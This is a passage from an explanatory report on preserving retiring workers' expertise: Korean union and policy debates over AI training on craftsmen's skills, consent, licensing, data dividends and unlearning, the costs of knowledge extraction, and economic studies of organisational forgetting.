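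The industry ministry's promise of consultation does not specify who would pay the craftsmen or how much. The labour ministry has given more general assurances. In February, before the programme began, it opened regular talks with the other confederation, the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions (KCTU). The vice-minister, Kwon Chang-jun, said these would bring workers' views into AI policy, according to The Korea Times' *labor govt launch consultative body* (2026). In July the labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, said that society as a whole had produced the gains from AI and that they did not belong to companies alone. He wanted public discussion of how to share them, but this is not a commitment to pay individual workers.

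The Korean Metal Workers' Union wants control over how employers use AI. Its leader, Park Sang-man, told The Korea Times that "no AI deployment should happen without workers at the table" (*Korea's largest industrial union criticizes employers*). The union is drafting contract clauses that would require advance notice, joint assessments of the effect on jobs, and disclosure of the data and algorithms used in personnel decisions. The clauses would also forbid secret monitoring and the complete replacement of human judgement. Park wants a legal right to approve or veto important AI projects, and wants robots to take the most dangerous work first.

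Unions and their allies disagree about whether workers should sell their know-how. In a television debate in February, the KCTU's leader, Yang Kyung-soo, called car workers' skill a great asset for training robots. He argued that even if workers do not own the robots, they should have a share of the wealth the robots create, which the government could use to create good jobs. The activist Hong Myeong-gyo (2026), in *민주노총, '사회적 대화 참여'가 아니라 '전략 없음'이 문제다!*, replied that skill cannot be separated from the person who has it. In his view, workers who accept payment are selling the raw material for their own replacement. He wants limits on data collection, a right to refuse and a requirement for workers' consent.

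Hong's position makes most sense for people who could have kept their jobs, because later payment may never make up for losing them. It offers less to someone who is retiring anyway and would welcome a fee. Yang's proposal would help both groups only indirectly, because the money would go to public job creation rather than to the people whose skill trained the robots.

A revised union law, in force since March 2026, lets Korean unions dispute management decisions that affect working conditions. On 3 September the labour ministry issued guidance on the scope of this right. Kim Sang-yu, a lawyer at the firm Hwawoo, explains that an employer need not bargain over the decision to adopt AI. It must bargain over consequences such as redeployment, job security, hours and safety once a change is "objectively expected", for example because it has drawn up a staffing plan. The possibility of job losses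 is not enough. If adopting AI means moving from three shifts to two, the union can bargain over the shift change but not over the decision to adopt AI.

The timing weakens the bargaining position of workers whose know-how the company wants. A company might record its press setters in 2026 and make no staffing plan until 2028. By the time it had to bargain over their jobs, it would already have the recordings, and an earlier promise of continued employment would be hard to enforce. A union could argue that wearing sensors is itself a change in working conditions. The guidance does not bind the courts, as Lim (2026) notes in *Korea limits scope for strikes over bonuses, AI and factory moves*, so the matter is not settled. Another Korean law requires employers with at least 30 staff to consult a joint council about new technology and monitoring equipment, but does not require the council's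 consent.

Both employers and unions criticised the guidance. ZDNet Korea reports that employers wanted redeployment caused by AI excluded from labour disputes as well, because otherwise unions could contest the staffing of almost any new technology. *New labor rules cloud Korea's chip project, draw fire from both sides* (Jung, 2026) describes the unions' criticism.

In *KCTU’s Digital Policy Push Risks Protecting Yesterday’s Jobs*, ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, accepts transparency rules but warns against requiring union consent for AI adoption. South Korea's working-age population is shrinking, and its output per hour is only 70% to 75% of the American level. ITIF thinks weak training is a bigger problem than harmful AI. In Korea, 13% of adults take part in learning, compared with an OECD average of 40%, and only 42% of firms that have adopted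 AI train staff to use it.

The argument is strongest where nobody is available to do the work, as in some shipyards. It is weaker where a company wants cheaper labour, because a delay may give workers time to negotiate or retrain. ITIF also points out that total employment rose by about 108,000 in the year to January 2026, but a national total can rise while experienced workers in a particular trade lose their jobs.

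According to ITIF, about 35% of workers in firms with 300 or more employees belong to a union, compared with only 1.3% in workplaces with 30 to 99 and 0.1% in firms with fewer than 30. The programme mainly targets small and medium-sized manufacturers. In the smallest of these, a union veto would rarely delay recording or protect workers, which weakens the arguments both for and against it.

### Consent forms and licence fees

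A consent form is cheap and doesn't require measuring what the worker contributed. It can also cover each use separately, so a worker might let colleagues use an interview but refuse to let the company train an AI system on it, as some of the professionals in Song and colleagues' experiment did. But the worker receives no payment unless the form includes a fee, and an employer can pressure one person more easily than a union or works council. Under the GDPR, a worker who has consented can later withdraw, though this does not make the earlier use unlawful. The form should therefore state what happens to a trained model after a withdrawal.

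Under a licence, the employer pays for specific uses over a set period. The price could depend on how much work the system replaces rather than how much data the worker supplies. Under a 2023 agreement with the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, studios pay actors for the days they would otherwise have worked when using a digital replica made with their participation. A chemical plant could pay Ruth for each night call that the system made unnecessary.

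That works for a stand-in for one identifiable worker, but not for a model trained on thousands of people, where nobody can say whose day of work it replaced. The employer must also be able to stop using a worker's contribution when the licence expires. Developers can make this easier by training a separate add-on to the model for each contributor and switching it off then.

### Sharing the returns

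Data dividends would give workers a continuing share of what a system built on their knowledge earns or saves. Zhang Linghan suggests that future law may need such "digital sharing". The employer could pay the dividend while it alone uses the system. But South Korea's planned national library would let other manufacturers benefit from a craftsman's knowledge, so either those manufacturers would have to pay a fee or a levy, or taxpayers would have to fund the dividend.

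Dividing the money is difficult because contributions overlap. Suppose a company trains a model on recordings of three equally skilled press setters. The model saves $80,000 a year with one setter's recordings, $95,000 with two and $100,000 with all three. Removing any one setter's recordings would reduce the savings by only $5,000. If the company paid each setter that amount, it would pay $15,000 in total and keep $85,000.

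An alternative is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which the group could have formed. Each setter is equally likely to come first, second or third, so the value is

(80,000 + 15,000 + 5,000) / 3 ≈ $33,333

This is nearly seven times as much for the same recordings. The method also distributes the whole saving, so the two sides would first have to agree on the company's share. An exact calculation requires the model's value for every possible combination of contributors. Thirty people form more than a billion combinations, so workers would have to trust an approximation. Neither method would reward someone who recorded a rare fault if the test of the model left that fault out.

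Korean unions may also struggle to win a dividend by striking, because the September guidance treats bonuses tied to a fixed percentage of company profits as outside mandatory bargaining. A fixed payment for each recording session would look more like ordinary wages and be simpler to calculate, but workers would not benefit if the system later proved very valuable.

### Deletion from a trained model

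The reliable way to remove Ruth's influence from a model's weights is to retrain the model without her data, at the employer's expense. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the cost by training separate parts of a system on separate portions of the data, so that a deletion requires retraining only one part. Developers have to plan for this from the start, and splitting the data can make the system less accurate. Faster methods adjust the finished model, but proving that they have removed everything is difficult.

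Regulators can demand the deletion of a model as well as the files used to train it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete models it had built with users' photos. European data protection authorities agreed in December 2024 that they could order the erasure of a model trained unlawfully on personal data. If deletion is not technically feasible, China's law requires the company to stop using the data for anything except storage and security. Nobody has settled how this rule applies to a model that remains in daily use.

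These powers apply to personal data, and a general rule about blocked strainers may no longer identify Ruth. She could therefore have her name and voice erased while her skill stayed in the model. A broader right to remove the skill would give mid-career workers bargaining power, but it would also let one retiree withdraw a safety warning that her successors relied on.

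## What extraction costs and when it pays

The first cost of recording an expert's knowledge is labour. The expert answers questions, an interviewer or engineer turns the answers into a usable record, the expert checks it, and someone has to keep it up to date after the expert leaves.

### Interviewers, experts and software

Sullivan and colleagues needed about 30 hours to analyse a single surgical procedure. Some of the work comes before the first interview, and Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, advises interviewers to study the manuals first. When he worked with people who interpret aerial photographs, he thought it would have made no sense to spend an expert's time on questions such as "What is limestone?"

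Hoffman also warns that transcribing interviews and sorting the statements into categories takes a lot of time. Speech recognition has since made transcription quick, and a language model can do a first sorting, though people still have to check it. In research projects, two people typically sort the same statements separately, and one of them can do the rest alone only if they agree on at least 85%.

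Interviewers need training too. The US Navy wanted a method that its course designers could learn and apply faster than the existing ones. Militello, Hutton and colleagues (1997) describe a streamlined method in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology*, which they taught in a six-hour workshop. The expert divides the task into three to six steps and picks out those that need judgement. The interviewer then asks for real examples of particular skills, such as noticing that something is wrong, and takes the expert through a simulated incident. Graduate students who tried the method produced accurate and useful training material, although the firm that designed it also ran the test. Militello and colleagues accept that the examples are less detailed than those from the critical decision method, so an employer may save on interviewers but get a less useful record.

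A budget can easily leave out the time an expert spends checking the extracted material. If a system extracts 2,000 items from an engineer's files and she spends three minutes checking each, that takes 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work just before she leaves.

AI projects that use sensors and new models cost far more than interviews. Each project in South Korea's programme has a budget of about $1 million. An employer that only wants a skill file or a searchable set of documents can spend much less on software, but it still needs the expert's time.

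### A budget from Sandia National Laboratories

*A Knowledge Continuity Management Program for the Energy, Infrastructure and Knowledge Systems Center* (Menicucci, 2006) itemises the costs of a plan for one part of Sandia, an American nuclear weapons and research laboratory. About 20 people left the centre each year, and the plan assumed that 13 would take part. Each would fill in a questionnaire about the job, with help from a manager, in about six hours. The questions covered current projects, sources of information, past mistakes, and which colleagues were friends or antagonists.

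Participants would receive $100 to $1,000, depending on their years of service and on whether they wrote a new job profile or updated an existing one, which would earn half as much. The rewards would cost $6,500 a year and a part-time coordinator $20,000, for a total of $26,500.

That total leaves out the departing employees' time. Menicucci puts the full cost of an experienced employee at $166 an hour, so six hours from each of 13 people would add about $13,000, and the managers' time would add to that.

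Menicucci estimated that each departure cost the centre $130,000, or about $1.7 million a year for 13 departures. He assumed that the questionnaires would halve this loss, saving $850,000 a year, which gave a projected annual return of 3,100%.

Nobody had measured the halving, which Menicucci thought a safe assumption for planning. Menicucci acknowledged that such savings are extremely difficult to measure, and proposed asking managers after six and twelve months how much time they had saved. The $130,000 is also a doubtful measure of lost knowledge. It is based on press and consultancy estimates that replacing a worker costs about a third of salary plus overheads in the first year and half as much again in the second, but a new employee has to learn many things that a predecessor's questionnaire cannot supply. Badalyan (2026), in *Crowded Career Ladders*, cites a much lower estimate of about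 two months' wages for hiring a highly skilled replacement, but notes that it understates the full cost of turnover.

Even so, the plan could have paid for itself. It would have cost about $39,500, including the participants' time. At $130,000 per departure, it needed to prevent only 2.3% of the loss to break even. A questionnaire that takes six hours can be worthwhile even if it captures little, provided that the successor reads it.

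### The value of a record that goes out of date

A simple formula can help an employer decide how much to spend on a more thorough record. Let V be what the expert's know-how is worth in a year, over and above what a novice could do without it. Let s be the transfer share, d the rate at which the record loses its usefulness each year, and r the discount rate, which allows for the fact that money received later is worth less. The record produces sV a year at first, and the present value of everything it will ever produce is

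value of the record = sV / (r + d)

In an illustrative case, an expert's know-how is worth $100,000 a year, the discount rate is 5%, and the record loses 15% of its usefulness a year. If the transfer share is 40%, the record is worth $40,000 / (0.05 + 0.15) = $200,000, compared with $50,000 if the share is 10%.

The second figure, $50,000, would pay for little careful interviewing. At Sandia's hourly rate, 30 hours of analysis per procedure would cost about $5,000, so recording ten procedures would use the whole budget and leave nothing for software.

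Upkeep can be worth more than the original interviews. Suppose that spending u a year stops the decay completely. The record is then worth (sV − u) / r, which is more than it would be worth without upkeep only if

u < sVd / (r + d)

With a transfer share of 40%, this limit is $30,000 a year. An employer who had to pay an engineer $50,000 a year to keep the record current would do better to let it go out of date.

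The result depends heavily on d, and good figures for it are scarce. IDC's *Fortune 500 companies will lose $12 billion in 1999* (1999), a press release from a market research firm, gives 3.2% as the share of corporate knowledge that is wrong or becomes obsolete each year, but does not explain how IDC arrived at that figure. The table compares that rate with the invented one.

| Transfer share | Yearly loss of usefulness | Value without upkeep | Upkeep pays only below (per year) |
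|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15% | $200,000 | $30,000 |
| 10% | 15% | $50,000 | $7,500 |
| 40% | 3.2% | $488,000 | $15,600 |
| 10% | 3.2% | $122,000 | $3,900 |

Real records seldom lose value so smoothly. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who judged fog by counting how many floors of the downtown buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., she expected pilots to be grounded until after lunch. Her rule might work for decades but would become useless as soon as the office moved.

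A record also loses value as the successor learns the job. If a new operator would take three years to learn to recognise a blocked strainer unaided, Ruth's explanation prevents only three years of worse decisions, at least until the next newcomer arrives. Upkeep cannot prevent this loss, so the limits in the table are generous.

Errors in the record reduce the value further. Suppose that relying on the record creates a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $1 million, an average loss of $10,000 a year. That loss cancels a quarter of the first year's benefit if the transfer share is 40%, and all of it if the share is 10%. At Ruth's plant, a warning not to speed up the pump may need more checking than the rest of the record combined.

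The formula applies to preservation, where the expert is leaving and the alternative is no record. If the worker could have stayed, the employer loses know-how worth $100,000 a year, and the record replaces only $40,000 of it in the first year. Replacing the worker then pays only if it saves more than $60,000 in wages and other costs that year. After five years without upkeep, the record supplies less than $20,000 a year, so the annual saving would have to exceed $80,000. The employer may also have to pay the worker to share the know-how.

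### Recording only what is scarce

Employers can improve the balance of costs and benefits by recording less. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government-owned power company, calculated in the late 1990s that about 4,000 employees, 30% of its workforce, could retire within five years. According to Nextgov's *Knowledge retention helps agencies retain employees' expertise* (2009), it then assessed more than 2,000 positions to find knowledge that was both critical and undocumented.

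TVA found that its nuclear engineers shared much of their specialised knowledge, so it could lose one of them without losing what that person knew. Far fewer people understood how river water corrodes pipes. In the formula, V is small for knowledge that several colleagues have, however hard it was to acquire. Jerry Landon, who managed the programme, compared the task to saving a few key pages instead of building a whole encyclopedia.

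Landon said the programme had shortened training for new employees without making the plants less safe, but Nextgov gives no figures for the saving or the cost. After an inspection, the TVA Office of the Inspector General found that business units could do better at carrying out head office's plans for an ageing workforce, and recommended that TVA fully implement its knowledge retention initiative.

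Selecting what to record also takes time. Specialists interviewed by Nextgov advise starting at least two years before a retirement. One said that two hours with a veteran a few days before she leaves would capture little of what she knows.

### Paying the expert to stay available

An employer can also postpone the loss of knowledge by bringing retirees back as consultants to advise their successors. Menicucci considered this option for Sandia. The retirees would earn more than senior staff (about $80 an hour, compared with $54) but cost Sandia less overall ($128 an hour, compared with $166) because their overheads would be much lower.

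In his main example, four senior employees retire and each comes back for 750 hours a year. The four retirees cost $384,000, and their four less senior replacements cost about $996,000. The total is within $1,000 of what the four senior employees cost before they retired. If some of Sandia's overheads pay for buildings and support staff that it would need anyway, the exchange is less favourable than it looks.

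Rehiring a retiree works well when a successor needs the knowledge only occasionally. At the same rate, 100 hours of advice a year would cost $12,800. Unlike a written record, the retiree can ask what the successor has already tried. The employer also pays only for help with problems that occur. But the arrangement ends when the retiree falls ill or loses interest, and advice about equipment becomes less reliable as the plant changes.

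Sandia also normally required retirees to wait 90 days before returning, unless they worked less than 250 hours a year. The wait could be a problem because a new employee may have the most questions in those three months. Consultants could explain decisions but not make them, because they were not allowed to lead projects or supervise staff.

Phased retirement avoids some of these problems because the expert remains an employee. At Sandia's full hourly cost, someone working 24 hours a week would cost about $207,000 a year, more than twice as much as a consultant working 750 hours. Menicucci proposed that managers approve part-time work only if the expert mentors a successor. Without such a condition, the expert may do the same job for fewer hours without teaching anyone.

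He thought the most effective method was for the successor to work beside the expert before the expert left, but Sandia could not afford to employ two people in one position for most technical and management jobs. A less senior employee cost about $249,000 a year, so six months of overlap would cost about $125,000. With the illustrative values used earlier, closing each tenth of the gap is worth $50,000, so the overlap would have to close a quarter of the gap to cover its cost, or less if the successor did useful work during those six months.

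An overlap does not preserve the knowledge permanently, because the successor may leave too. Staff turnover at the Sandia centre was about 12% a year, counting retirements and moves to other jobs. At that rate, the knowledge gained from an overlap could disappear about as fast as an illustrative record loses its usefulness.

### What later retirement does to younger colleagues

Governments have tried a broader alternative, raising the pension age, which keeps whole groups of experienced workers in their jobs. In December 2011 Italy tightened its pension rules with less than a month's notice, and some firms had to keep people who had been about to retire. Economists could compare these firms with otherwise similar ones that were less affected because their older workers had slightly different birth dates or contribution records.

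*Career Spillovers in Internal Labor Markets* (Bianchi, Bovini and colleagues, 2021) studied private firms with 10 to 200 workers after a reform delayed retirements. For each year of average delay, the growth rate of younger colleagues' wages fell by 2.5% from its pre-reform level. Over four years, that cost a younger worker up to €718. Workers aged 55 or over who were not yet close to retirement lost up to €2,951, probably because they were next in line for promotion. Firms also increased layoffs by 10% and reduced hiring by 2%.

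These effects depended on whether firms had jobs to promote people into. In shrinking firms, wage growth fell by 8% for each year of delay, but in the fastest-growing firms it hardly changed.

*Workforce Aging, Pension Reforms, and Firm Outcomes* (Carta, D'Amuri and von Wachter, 2021) reports a better outcome for young people from the same reform. In firms with at least 50 employees, a 10% increase in the number of older workers led to 1.8% more young workers and 1.3% more middle-aged ones. Output and labour costs rose in proportion, so neither productivity nor cost per worker changed. The paper suggests that older workers have skills that firms cannot easily hire, and that keeping these workers makes it worthwhile to employ more people alongside them.

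The findings on pay and promotion can both be right, since a firm may employ more young people and promote them more slowly. The findings on hiring are harder to reconcile. Firm size may explain part of the difference, because a firm with 15 employees may have only one senior post. The measurements also differ. Bianchi and colleagues used the average delay among workers close to retirement, which is the same whether a firm of 100 people keeps one such worker or ten. Carta and colleagues measured the number of delayed retirements relative to the size of the whole firm, and think this explains why their results differ from those of another study of the reform, which found fewer jobs for young people.

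Evidence from other countries is closer to the less favourable result. A Dutch reform raised the retirement age by 13 months, and *Longer Careers* (2023) reports that affected firms delayed and reduced replacement hiring and that coworkers' earnings fell. Badalyan studied a German reform that raised women's early retirement age by at least three years. Firms made about 0.63 fewer outside hires and 0.46 fewer promotions for each older woman they retained because of the reform.

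Badalyan also found that the losses from retaining an older worker were concentrated among people in the same kind of job. Colleagues in other jobs could gain if the older worker had skills specific to the firm. If Ruth stayed on, for example, a maintenance planner might benefit, but the operator waiting for her position would not.

None of these studies measured know-how, and the reforms kept people at work whether or not anyone depended on them. An employer should get more for its money by persuading one scarce expert to stay another year than it would from a law that keeps everyone. It could reduce the harm to colleagues by promoting the successor on the expert's original retirement date and making the expert an adviser.

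### Where the popular figures come from

Companies that sell knowledge management often justify it with much larger numbers than these. One of the most persistent claims is that Fortune 500 companies lose $31.5 billion a year by failing to share knowledge. The figure goes back at least to October 1999, when IDC estimated in a press release that the loss that year was $12 billion and forecast that it would reach $31.5 billion by 2003.

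IDC attributed the loss to repeated intellectual work, substandard performance and people's inability to find what they needed. It did not list retirement, and its release mentions staff turnover only as one of three reasons, along with mismanagement and hoarding, why 4.5% of corporate knowledge was unavailable. In the same release, IDC forecast that spending on knowledge management would grow from $2 billion to more than $12 billion over the same period, and advertised its report on that market.

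In May 2004, HR Magazine (2004) reported the forecast as fact, writing that the companies lost "at least $31.5 billion a year" and crediting IDC. The consultancy Serious Insights repeats the number and cites a 2004 work by Babcock, apparently the same article. Nuclino (2018), a software company's blog, still gave it as a current annual loss 15 years after the date of the forecast. The figure can be traced to a prediction, but the release gives no calculation for it. Employers cannot use it to estimate what one retirement will cost.

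Skyline Knowledge Center's *Inefficient Knowledge-sharing costs large US Businesses $47M a Year* gives two newer figures, which it credits to a report by Panopto, a seller of video software. The first is the $47 million in the title, and the second is that 42% of the knowledge used at work is unique to the individual employee. Skyline concludes that more than two-fifths of the work would stall overnight if the employees with this knowledge left. That doesn't follow even if the 42% is accurate, because colleagues can relearn some of the knowledge, and some of it concerns work that can wait.

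Nobody can check the claim that 80% of a company's knowledge is undocumented, and it is easy to confuse with a survey finding about how many organisations plan to retain knowledge. Jay Liebowitz, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, told Nextgov that surveys by him and others consistently found that 80% of organisations had no formal strategy for retaining knowledge. Surveys can establish this by counting organisations, but whether an organisation has a strategy doesn't show how much of its knowledge is written down.

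## What organisations lose when experienced workers leave

Production records are a better guide than consultancy figures to how much an organisation loses when experienced workers leave. They show how much labour went into each ship or aircraft, so economists can look for periods when a factory began to need more labour for the same work.

Factories usually improve with practice. In 1936 T. P. Wright reported that the labour needed for each aircraft fell by about 20% every time the total number built doubled. Organisational forgetting is the decline over time in the productive knowledge an organisation has built up. Without it, a factory could stop for a year and restart at the same productivity.

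### How economists measure forgetting

The usual model treats a factory's experience as a stock. Each month's production adds to the stock, and part of what was there before disappears:

K(t) = kK(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here K(t) is the factory's experience at the start of month t, q(t−1) is the number of units it produced the month before, and k is the share of experience it retains from one month to the next. If k is 1, the factory's experience equals its total past output. If k is less than 1, recent production counts for more than old production.

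The model then links experience to the labour each unit needs, for example with the formula L = A / Kᵇ, where A and b are constants. Economists choose the values of k and b that best fit the factory's records. Small differences in k add up to large ones over a year without production:

| Share retained each month (k) | Time until half is gone | Share left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.4 months | 3% |
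| 0.85 | 4.3 months | 14% |
| 0.94 | 11 months | 48% |
| 0.96 | 17 months | 61% |

A factory with steady output eventually gains as much experience each month as it loses. Its stock of experience then equals q / (1 − k), where q is monthly output and k is the share of the stock kept from one month to the next. The stock is 25 months' output if k is 0.96 and four months' output if k is 0.75.

Experience may disappear because people leave or get out of practice, or because a company loses documents or moves workers to unfamiliar jobs. The model does not separate these causes, so an estimate of k does not measure the loss from one retirement.

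### Liberty ships

The best-known estimate comes from American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated that the yards retained about 75% of their experience from month to month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building ships for a year would have kept only about 3% of it.

Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used historical records to show that rising output per worker at Calship, one of the largest Liberty shipyards, went together with more equipment per worker and lower quality. He measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew. Some of the increase in output that looked like the result of learning therefore came from extra equipment or lower-quality work.

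*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) later used new data, compiled from files in the National Archives, to account for changes in the kinds of ship a yard produced. A yard that switches to a more difficult ship will need more labour even if it has forgotten nothing. Thompson concluded that forgetting was much slower than earlier studies had reported, and "may well be zero".

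*The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a popular account by kingcnut, quotes the writer César Hidalgo as putting Thompson's estimate at 3% to 6% a month, enough for an idle yard to lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is true only at the top of the range, since a yard losing 3% a month would still have 69% after a year. Thompson's own summary allows that there may be no loss at all.

### The Lockheed TriStar

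The Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, an airliner, provides stronger evidence that organisations forget. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* used company records of the labour that went into the 250 aircraft Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Labour per aircraft at first fell with experience, as is usual, and number 112 took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose to a second peak with number 181, which Lockheed completed in March 1980.

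Demand for airliners was unstable in the 1970s, and Lockheed's output ranged from 4 to 42 aircraft a year. A manufacturer that lays people off in a slump often cannot rehire the same workers when orders recover. Benkard estimated that Lockheed retained 96% of its experience from one month to the next, so 61% of the experience it had at the start of a year remained at the end. By his estimates, a year without production would have raised the labour needed for the next aircraft by about 36%.

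Allowing for forgetting explained more than three-quarters of the variation that the ordinary learning curve did not. Benkard also checked other explanations. A strike in late 1977 had little effect on the production schedule because output was already very low. A shorter version of the aircraft, introduced in 1978, did contribute. Only about 70% of the experience from the original carried over, so the first shorter aircraft needed about 25% more labour than another original would have. Ignoring this would have made forgetting look faster than it was.

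Lockheed could also lose know-how when workers changed jobs within the company. Under the machinists' union contract, senior workers had first claim on better jobs and, during layoffs, could displace junior colleagues. Filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people. An experienced riveter might still work at Lockheed but be learning a different job.

Benkard's data cannot separate the effect of turnover from the effect of individuals forgetting tasks they rarely repeated. In *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, Brachet and David (2011) separated the two using data on ambulance companies and found that individuals' skills decayed considerably. Even an employer that keeps all its experts may therefore need to have them practise, especially for emergencies.

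Forgetting is hard to detect where production is steady. Benkard points out that the same records could fit a 20% learning rate with no forgetting or a 25% rate with 5% forgetting. He expects forgetting to matter most where work is labour-intensive, people learn by repeating tasks and turnover is high. This describes aircraft assembly better than a refinery, where much of the learning may go into equipment settings.

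### A car plant whose new shift did not start from scratch

A car plant offers the clearest contrast with Lockheed. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) followed an American assembly plant for a year after it redesigned both its cars and how it built them. The plant's software recorded problems at several hundred points along the line for about 190,000 cars. Average defects per car fell from about 70 to 20 in the first eight weeks, then more slowly to about 10.

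A second shift started seven weeks after the first, with new workers who had spent a week watching the job. From the beginning they had slightly fewer defects per car than the first shift, and they averaged 5% to 10% fewer over the year. If the know-how had been mainly in the heads of the first shift, the newcomers should have started with about 70 defects per car.

Teams at the plant wrote their problems on a whiteboard, and about every two weeks managers came round to fix those worth the cost. If a worker discovers that a clip keeps slipping and an engineer changes the clip, the fix remains after the worker leaves. This also extracts workers' knowledge, but builds it into the equipment and routine, so newcomers can benefit without having to read about it.

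The data on absences support the same conclusion. Defects rose only slightly when more workers were absent. Levitt and colleagues calculate that cutting absences to the level of the plant's better weeks would have lowered defects by about 1%.

This evidence is a limited guide to the effects of retirement. An absent worker usually comes back, and colleagues can cover for a day or two without facing the problems that only that person can solve. The first shift was also still there to help the second. Levitt and colleagues accept that the newcomers might have learned everything in their week of watching, though this would not explain why they did better than the people they watched. Putting windscreens into thousands of similar cars also gives engineers far more chances to improve a process than assembling 250 aircraft does.

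The plant's know-how was also specific to the car. When the plant introduced a second version of the model, and later a third, each began with many more defects than the established version had by then. Engineers and workers had to learn about each new product even though the equipment was the same.

Levitt and colleagues also estimated that the plant lost 3% to 7% of its experience each week, which is much faster than at Lockheed. But adding forgetting to the model hardly improved its fit, so this figure deserves little weight. This is another reason not to apply one industry's estimate of k to another.

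### Unexpected deaths in small German firms

To measure what a firm loses when a worker leaves, economists need to know what would have happened if the person had stayed. Comparing firms that lose people with firms that don't is misleading, because workers often leave when a firm is already in trouble.

Studying unexpected deaths largely avoids this problem. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) examines about 34,000 deaths at German firms with fewer than 30 employees, comparing each firm with a similar one where nobody died that year. It excludes people who had been in hospital or ill for a long time in the previous five years, since their firms might have had time to prepare.

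After a worker died, their colleagues earned about 0.6% more the following year and were more likely to stay. Over five years, the extra pay for all the remaining workers in a firm came to about €4,241, or 13% of the dead worker's annual pay. If the employer could have hired someone equally good, it would have had no reason to pay more to keep the others.

The pay increases went mainly to people in the same occupation, who could take over some of the work. When a manager or a highly specialised worker died, pay fell for colleagues in other occupations, which suggests they had depended on that person to do their own jobs well. The effects were larger where few people in the local labour market had the same occupation.

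Jäger and colleagues used a model of hiring and pay to estimate that replacing a worker cost between 65% and 278% of annual salary. Employer surveys typically put the cost of hiring and training at about one month's pay. The model's estimates are higher partly because they also include what the firm spends on keeping its remaining staff and the cost of losing a worker who suited the job unusually well.

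Even so, employers should be careful with the higher figures, because they depend on the model's assumptions about how firms set pay and reflect the difficulty of recruiting as well as lost know-how. The German records contained no suitable data on sales or productivity, so the study cannot show whether the firms' work got worse. A death also leaves no time for a handover, so a planned retirement should cost less if the employer uses the notice to arrange one.

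### Experienced nurses

Hospital records come closer to measuring the work itself. In *Human Capital and Productivity in a Team Environment*, Bartel, Beaulieu and colleagues (2014) studied 907,993 patients on 151 wards in US veterans' hospitals. They compared each patient's actual length of stay with the length expected from the diagnosis and other characteristics, then looked at whether stays on a ward changed from month to month as nurses came and went.

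Patients' stays were 1.33% shorter when the nurses on their ward had worked there a year longer on average. Nurses' time elsewhere in the same hospital and their total years in the profession made no detectable difference. This suggests that the benefit comes from knowledge of a particular ward, such as how its doctors like to work or which colleague to call when a patient gets worse. Temporary nurses from agencies, who often arrived at short notice, did not shorten stays.

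When an experienced nurse left a ward and nobody replaced her, patients' stays that month were about 0.75% longer, even after allowing for the drop in average experience. The departure of a nurse who had been there for less than a year had no clear effect. The arrival of a new nurse was about as disruptive as the departure of an experienced one, probably because the team had to spend time showing the newcomer how things worked.

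If a nurse with 20 years on a 20-nurse ward retires and a beginner takes over the post, the ward's average experience falls by a year. Together, the study's estimates for lost experience and for the change of staff imply that patients would stay about 2% longer in the first month, or roughly two and a half hours on a five-day stay. The effect on each patient is small, but a ward treats hundreds of patients a year.

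The 0.75% estimate is imprecise, and a shorter stay only roughly indicates better care. Bartel and colleagues found no further disruption a month later, so the team seems to have adjusted quickly, although the lost experience takes much longer to rebuild.

### Early retirement of Illinois teachers

In the early 1990s Illinois let teachers aged 50 or over buy five extra years of age and service towards their pensions if they retired immediately. Retirements of experienced teachers tripled, and the state's schools lost 10% of their teachers in two years. The typical retiree had 27 years' experience, and the typical replacement had fewer than three.

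*Early Retirement Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fitzpatrick and Lovenheim, 2013) compared schools that had many teachers with at least 15 years' experience with schools that had few. The first group stood to lose more of these teachers to an early retirement offer. Before the offer, test scores in the two groups had followed similar trends. Afterwards, scores in the schools with more of these teachers did not fall, and reading scores rose slightly. Schools with poorer pupils or lower scores may have gained more, but the differences were too uncertain to establish this.

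Scores held up, although research on individual teachers suggested they would drop, because beginners usually get worse results than experienced colleagues. Smaller classes do not explain this, since the number of pupils per teacher hardly changed. Fitzpatrick and Lovenheim suspect that the teachers who accepted the offer were less effective than those who stayed or those who replaced them. Teachers who are tired of the job have more reason to take an early pension.

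The result is therefore a poor guide to what happens when an employer loses someone it would have kept. It does show that long service doesn't prove a worker has valuable know-how. The pupils' scores also covered only the four school years after the first retirements, and they could not measure everything an older teacher does, such as calming an angry parent or helping a struggling new colleague.

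### What makes a loss large or small

The three studies measure different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. The studies still suggest where an employer should expect problems.

A worker's know-how matters more when nobody nearby shares it. Illinois had tens of thousands of teachers doing much the same job, and a new teacher could ask the one next door. The German results were stronger in occupations where local replacements were scarce. The Tennessee Valley Authority found its few experts on pipe corrosion harder to spare than any one of its nuclear engineers.

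Organisations lose more when colleagues depend on each other's work. Nurses hand patients over to each other several times a day, so a new nurse can slow down the whole ward, whereas a teacher mostly works alone and a weak replacement affects only that teacher's class. When a manager died, even colleagues who did other kinds of work seem to have become less valuable to the firm.

The most important know-how may concern rare events, and studies of averages will miss it. For example, a plant might have an expert who can prevent a kind of accident that would otherwise happen in one year out of ten and cost $2 million. Replacing the expert with someone cheaper would save $60,000 a year, but accidents would cost an average of $200,000 a year. Yet there is a 59% chance that no accident would happen in the first five years, in which case the plant would have saved $300,000 and the decision would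 seem to have been right.

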